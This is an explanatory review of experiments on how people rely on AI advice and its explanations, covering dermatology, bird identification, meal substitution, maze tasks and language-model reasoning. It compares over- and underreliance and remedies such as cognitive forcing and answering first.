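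The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was right and the model agreed, so people had little reason to read further. Across all cases, the 283 participants in the analysis took about half as long over their final choice when the model agreed with them as when it disagreed. They took less than five seconds in 44.8 percent of cases. The quickest final choices were no less accurate than the slowest, probably because people took longer over difficult cases.

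This fits the cost-benefit account, since an explanation is more worth reading when the advice conflicts with one's own answer. But reading for longer did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad. When the model disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 42.9 percent of the time. They switched in 48 percent of the cases where the model was right and in 34 percent of those where it was wrong. A simple measure of how well people choose which advice to follow is

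acceptance gap = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

Here the gap is 14 percentage points. Someone who followed all advice, or none of it, would have a gap of zero.

Bar charts and texts made people more likely to switch, while highlights had no significant effect. Spillner and colleagues write that people were 4.9 times as likely to switch with a bar chart and 6.5 times as likely with a text, but these figures are odds ratios, and reading them as ratios of probabilities exaggerates the difference. If a person switched in 40 percent of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 4.9 would raise this to about 77 percent, which is slightly less than twice as often. The true figure could be anywhere from 44 to 93 percent.

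When given text explanations, people without AI experience switched to the model's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3 percent) as when it was right (76.7 percent), a gap of 3.4 points. Among people with AI experience, the gap with text explanations was 14.2 points. With bar charts, however, the experienced group followed wrong advice more often than right advice (59.0 versus 53.0 percent).

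The comparison between formats is weaker than it looks because the researchers collected the data in two rounds. The first round tested highlights and no explanation, using advice the researchers had fixed in advance. The second tested bar charts and texts, using a real model and SHAP scores. These differences between the rounds could have caused some of the difference in switching.

### Lay people and doctors

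*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of skin diagnoses on lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the December 2025 preprint's experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a saliency map, similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction, a written explanation from GPT-4V (a language model that can process images), or nothing more.

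With the model's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. People would have done better by always copying the model, which was right 83.3 percent of the time. The table shows how the advice changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
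| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the model more, which helped when it was right and harmed when it was wrong. They look best overall because the model was right on five out of six photographs. If it had been right on only half, and people had reacted the same way, the written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points, and showing only the prediction would have lowered it by 3.0.

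Much of the harm came from the advice itself, since a wrong prediction lowered people's performance by 14.6 points even without an explanation. Saliency maps, the only feature-importance display in the experiment, changed the results by less than a point. Written explanations did significantly more harm than the prediction alone (p = 0.035), but the formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

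GPT-4V had to justify whatever the model had predicted. When the model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, the written explanation pointed out that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and a lay person would have had trouble knowing that it was not decisive. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

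The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, with up to three suggestions. Without help, their first suggestion was right 11.5 percent of the time, and the model's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The prediction alone helped them most and the written explanation least, but the difference was not significant.

Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues think the doctors' expertise protected them. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu as saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the model against their training. That is plausible, but the doctors' accuracy was already low, and a doctor who would have been wrong anyway can adopt the model's wrong answer without becoming less accurate.

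The researchers also tested 320 medical students so they could compare people on the same task. They classed participants as deferential if they gave no correct answers when the model was wrong. Deference was more common among students than doctors, and among people who knew less about skin disease. But this measure also counts people as deferential if they ignored the model and made their own mistakes. Deferential people were also less accurate before they saw any advice, but this finding has the same problem, since people who know less will more often make mistakes on the cases that the model gets wrong.

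### Highlighted features and similar examples

Measuring changes of mind avoids this problem. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to identify the species of 12 birds using reference pictures. Participants gave an answer, saw the model's, and could then change their own. The model was right about seven of the 12 birds, so it was about as accurate as the participants were on their own.

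One group saw only the model's answer. The other groups also saw either a saliency map made with SHAP, two similar pictures from the model's training data, or those two pictures with SHAP highlights. The researchers calculated how often people replaced a wrong answer with the model's right one, and how often they kept a right answer when the model was wrong. Instead of the second rate, the table shows how often people gave up a right answer when the model was wrong.

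| Explanation | Adopted right advice | Gave up a right answer | Acceptance gap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 11.2% | 29.9 | +7.2 |
| Saliency map | 33.1% | 16.3% | 16.8 | +4.1 |
| Similar pictures | 49.0% | 20.7% | 28.3 | +7.3 |
| Similar pictures with highlights | 50.4% | 27.3% | 23.1 | +5.5 |

People who saw similar pictures, with or without highlights, adopted right advice more often than those who saw saliency maps. They also gave up right answers more often than people who saw no explanation. The pictures therefore made the advice more persuasive without making people better at judging it. None of the explanations improved accuracy notably more than the advice alone did.

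The saliency-map results do not fit well with the competence account. If the mere presence of an explanation made people follow advice, the maps should have raised acceptance of right advice too, but people accepted right advice less often with the maps than with no explanation. Neither difference between the saliency-map group and the group without explanations was significant, so the maps may have had no effect. Saliency maps also made little difference in the skin experiment with lay people. People may find a coloured picture too vague to be convincing.

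Casolin and colleagues also asked people to guess the model's answers for four new birds from the explanations alone. When the model was wrong and the explanation was good, people guessed its answer correctly 33.6 points more often with similar pictures than with saliency maps. But the pictures did not help people reject the model's wrong answers in the main task. People can predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is right, and a picture of a similar bird can make a wrong answer look reasonable.

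A newer experiment suggests that feature-importance explanations can both reduce and increase reliance on wrong advice. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (*Unveiling the hidden layer*, 2026) gave 200 people a model's advice on classifying prices, with or without these explanations. The explanations made the model seem more transparent. Greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But it was also associated with more trust in the model's competence and a stronger feeling that the model was responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more such switches.

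This partly supports both accounts, since some people apparently used the explanation to check the advice while others took it as reassurance. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations people saw, not their feelings of trust and responsibility. People who tend to follow advice may also tend to trust it.

### Making people think before they accept advice

If people avoid thinking about explanations, designers can try to make them think by using a technique called cognitive forcing. Doctors use it when they pause or work through a checklist before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues adapted it for people who receive advice from a model.

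In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. They chose the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten. A simulated model recommended replacements and explained them using two features, the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the meals, the model misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing a different ingredient.

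Some participants worked without the model. Others saw its advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the model was uncertain. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** people saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- **Answer first:** people made their own choice, then saw the advice and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** people had to wait 30 seconds for the advice.

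The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the model was wrong.

| Choice when the model was wrong | Immediate advice | Forcing | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse than those who had no model to mislead them. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which was not significant.

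Forcing did not make people more accurate overall either. Across all meals, they chose the right ingredient to remove 56 percent of the time with immediate advice and 57 percent with forcing. They did much better with forcing when the model was wrong, but the published averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent when it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice.

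A fall in overreliance can be misleading by itself. Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model that is right about 80 of them, and follows 90 percent of the right advice and 60 percent of the wrong advice. The person makes 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions. If a remedy lowers both rates by 15 points, overreliance (the rate of following wrong advice) falls to 45 percent, but the person makes only 60 + 11 = 71 correct decisions. The acceptance gap, which is the difference between the two rates, is still 30 points, so the remedy has made the person more sceptical overall without improving their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

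Rejecting more right advice in order to follow less wrong advice can still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does much more harm. Someone who accepts a false reassurance about a melanoma may die, while someone who rejects a correct one may only need an extra appointment. But this trade does not improve calibration, because it exchanges one kind of mistake for another.

Forcing has other drawbacks. A 30-second wait before each decision adds 50 minutes to 100 decisions. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). The effect on preference is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. People rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with immediate advice, not a significant difference. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly a correlation in which people who liked and trusted their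 system more did worse when its advice was wrong.

The benefit may also depend on personality. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. When the model was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct decisions from 2 to 11 percent among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the rise from 3 to 6 percent was not significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier measure, choosing which ingredient to remove.

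### Making mistakes cheap to spot

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance without forcing participants to think. In five experiments with 731 people in total, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated model suggested an exit and, in the main experiments, was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, which went through a wall when the model was wrong.

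The first experiment varied the size of the maze. In a 10-by-10 grid, people could easily find the exit themselves, and the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance. It did not help in a 25-by-25 grid either, although the researchers had expected it to. But in a 50-by-50 grid, people followed wrong advice less often when they saw the path. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, while checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker.

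In the second experiment, the model's path appeared as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which contained the same route but were tedious to check. People followed more wrong advice with the directions than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.

This result favours the cost-benefit account, because even an explanation that people can hardly use should make the model look competent. But the experiment was not an entirely fair test of the competence account. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed things that might raise trust, by calling the model's answers "suggestions" and not stating its accuracy. Participants had also practised with the model and seen it make mistakes, which gave them better evidence of its competence than the presence of an explanation.

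The third experiment made mistakes even more obvious. For one group, the path stopped at a wall, and for another it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody in the second group followed any wrong advice. That group had only 15 people, and each saw just a few wrong suggestions, so the true rate may not be zero. The result still suggests that overreliance is avoidable.

In the fourth experiment, people followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This fits the cost-benefit account well, but it presumably also fits the competence account, since higher stakes would motivate people to think harder. The fifth experiment measured how much money explanations were worth to people. Explanations were worth more to them when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

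Highlighted paths seem to have avoided the main drawback of forcing. In the largest mazes, people who saw them were also more accurate overall, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Showing people where the model went wrong gave them a reason to reject that answer without becoming suspicious of every suggestion. The warning about unusual flats in the apartment-price experiments likewise gave people a reason to doubt a specific price.

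The same benefit would be hard to get from a feature-importance chart. A path that crosses a wall proves that the suggestion is wrong, but the SHAP contributions for the flat with three bathrooms provide no such proof. The chart removes little of the work of checking, because a buyer still has to know what flats sell for. Remedies that only make a display easier to read accurately, such as the colour correction for text heatmaps, would not change this even if they worked.

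Similar examples look more promising because a buyer could compare the predicted price with the sale prices of similar flats. But in the skin experiment, the similar images always had the same diagnosis as the model's prediction, so they could only support a wrong prediction, never contradict it. Also showing the closest images with the opposite diagnosis would give people something to check the prediction against, though neither Xu and colleagues nor Casolin and colleagues tested this.

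### Asking for the user's answer first

The simplest kind of forcing is asking people to commit to an answer before they see any advice. This should make them less likely to start from the model's answer and look for reasons to accept it. Committing first may have protected people in the third apartment-price experiment, where visible coefficients did no harm. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who answered first agreed with the model less often.

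Xu and colleagues directly tested the effect of answering before or after seeing a model's advice. Half of their participants answered first, then saw the advice and answered again. The other half saw the advice with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Both halves had received the same information by the time they gave their second answer.

The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of these second answers. Among lay people, the difference was half a point and the uncertainty range was narrow, so a large overall benefit is unlikely. Among doctors, the range extended from about nine points in one direction to five in the other, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

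Seeing the advice first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, though the increase was not significant for any of the four formats. Among doctors, the largest increase, 19 points, came with written explanations. Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" for asking clinicians to answer first, which is too strong, partly because lay people were classified as deferential or not based only on the two wrong predictions each of them saw.

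In the analysis by Spillner and colleagues, people gave up a right answer in 34 percent of the cases where the model contradicted it, even though everyone had answered first. They also kept a wrong answer in 52 percent of the cases where the model could have corrected it. The longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people become attached to an answer they have worked on, so asking people to answer first may increase underreliance as well as reduce overreliance.

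Forming an opinion before seeing the model's advice takes little extra time when people would have formed one anyway, as a doctor examining a patient does. It takes more when the model is meant to spare people the task. Someone who needs help with a maze of 2,500 squares gains little from a tool if they have to solve the maze first.

### Telling people about a model's limits

A briefing happens only once, so it doesn't slow people down at every decision. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a briefing helps lay people judge a model that looks for melanoma. Each of the 418 British participants rated 15 of the model's predictions. For each prediction, they saw the skin lesion, a melanoma score, a reliability score that was lower when the image was unlike the model's training data, and a saliency map.

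Before they began, all participants learned how the system worked and how to read the display. The researchers then varied the rest of the briefing:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the model was confident
- two examples in which it was unsure
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction although the lesion was the same

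For each case, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was. The researchers compared the ratings with six measures of the model's real performance, such as the share of predictions that were correct.

Confident and unsure examples had about the same effect, and neither improved calibration. Only the demonstration of the model's limits made a difference compared with the briefing without examples, and not consistently. It changed how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance on three of the six measures, and how closely their accuracy estimates matched it on four. The briefings made no difference to scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the system after adjusting for how trusting people were to begin with.

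For trust in individual predictions, the set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in calibration, while the briefing added about 3 percent. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how good the predictions were, but arithmetic could explain part of this result. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, they would be 10 points off when the model was right on 80 percent of their cases and 20 points off when it was right on 50 percent. The set of cases would then seem to affect calibration even though nobody had noticed anything. The set explained only 6.4 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

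People also showed no sign of becoming better calibrated over the 15 cases. They never found out which predictions were correct, and someone who doesn't know what melanoma looks like can't learn when to trust a model without that feedback.

The experiment measured trust but not reliance, because participants didn't make a diagnosis that the model could influence. Their answers to the three questions were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so they may have treated trust and estimated accuracy as the same thing. Briefing people about limits is honest and takes little effort, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes lay people reject more wrong advice while still accepting right advice.

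### Explanations written by language models

Experiments with language models show partly the same pattern. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, published in May 2026, people judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, with one of five kinds of information. One kind was the full reasoning text the model generates before it answers.

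| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

A one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, as the written explanations did in the skin experiment. People also found it the most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards.

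People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against an answer. The paper concludes that only these arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was just as large when they saw the full reasoning, and it was larger with every kind of explanation than with none. With 25 people in each group, the differences between the explanations are uncertain.

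The same paper cites a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues, who tested several ways to reduce overreliance on language models. The methods reduced overreliance but did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the model. Cognitive forcing had the same result in the meal experiment.
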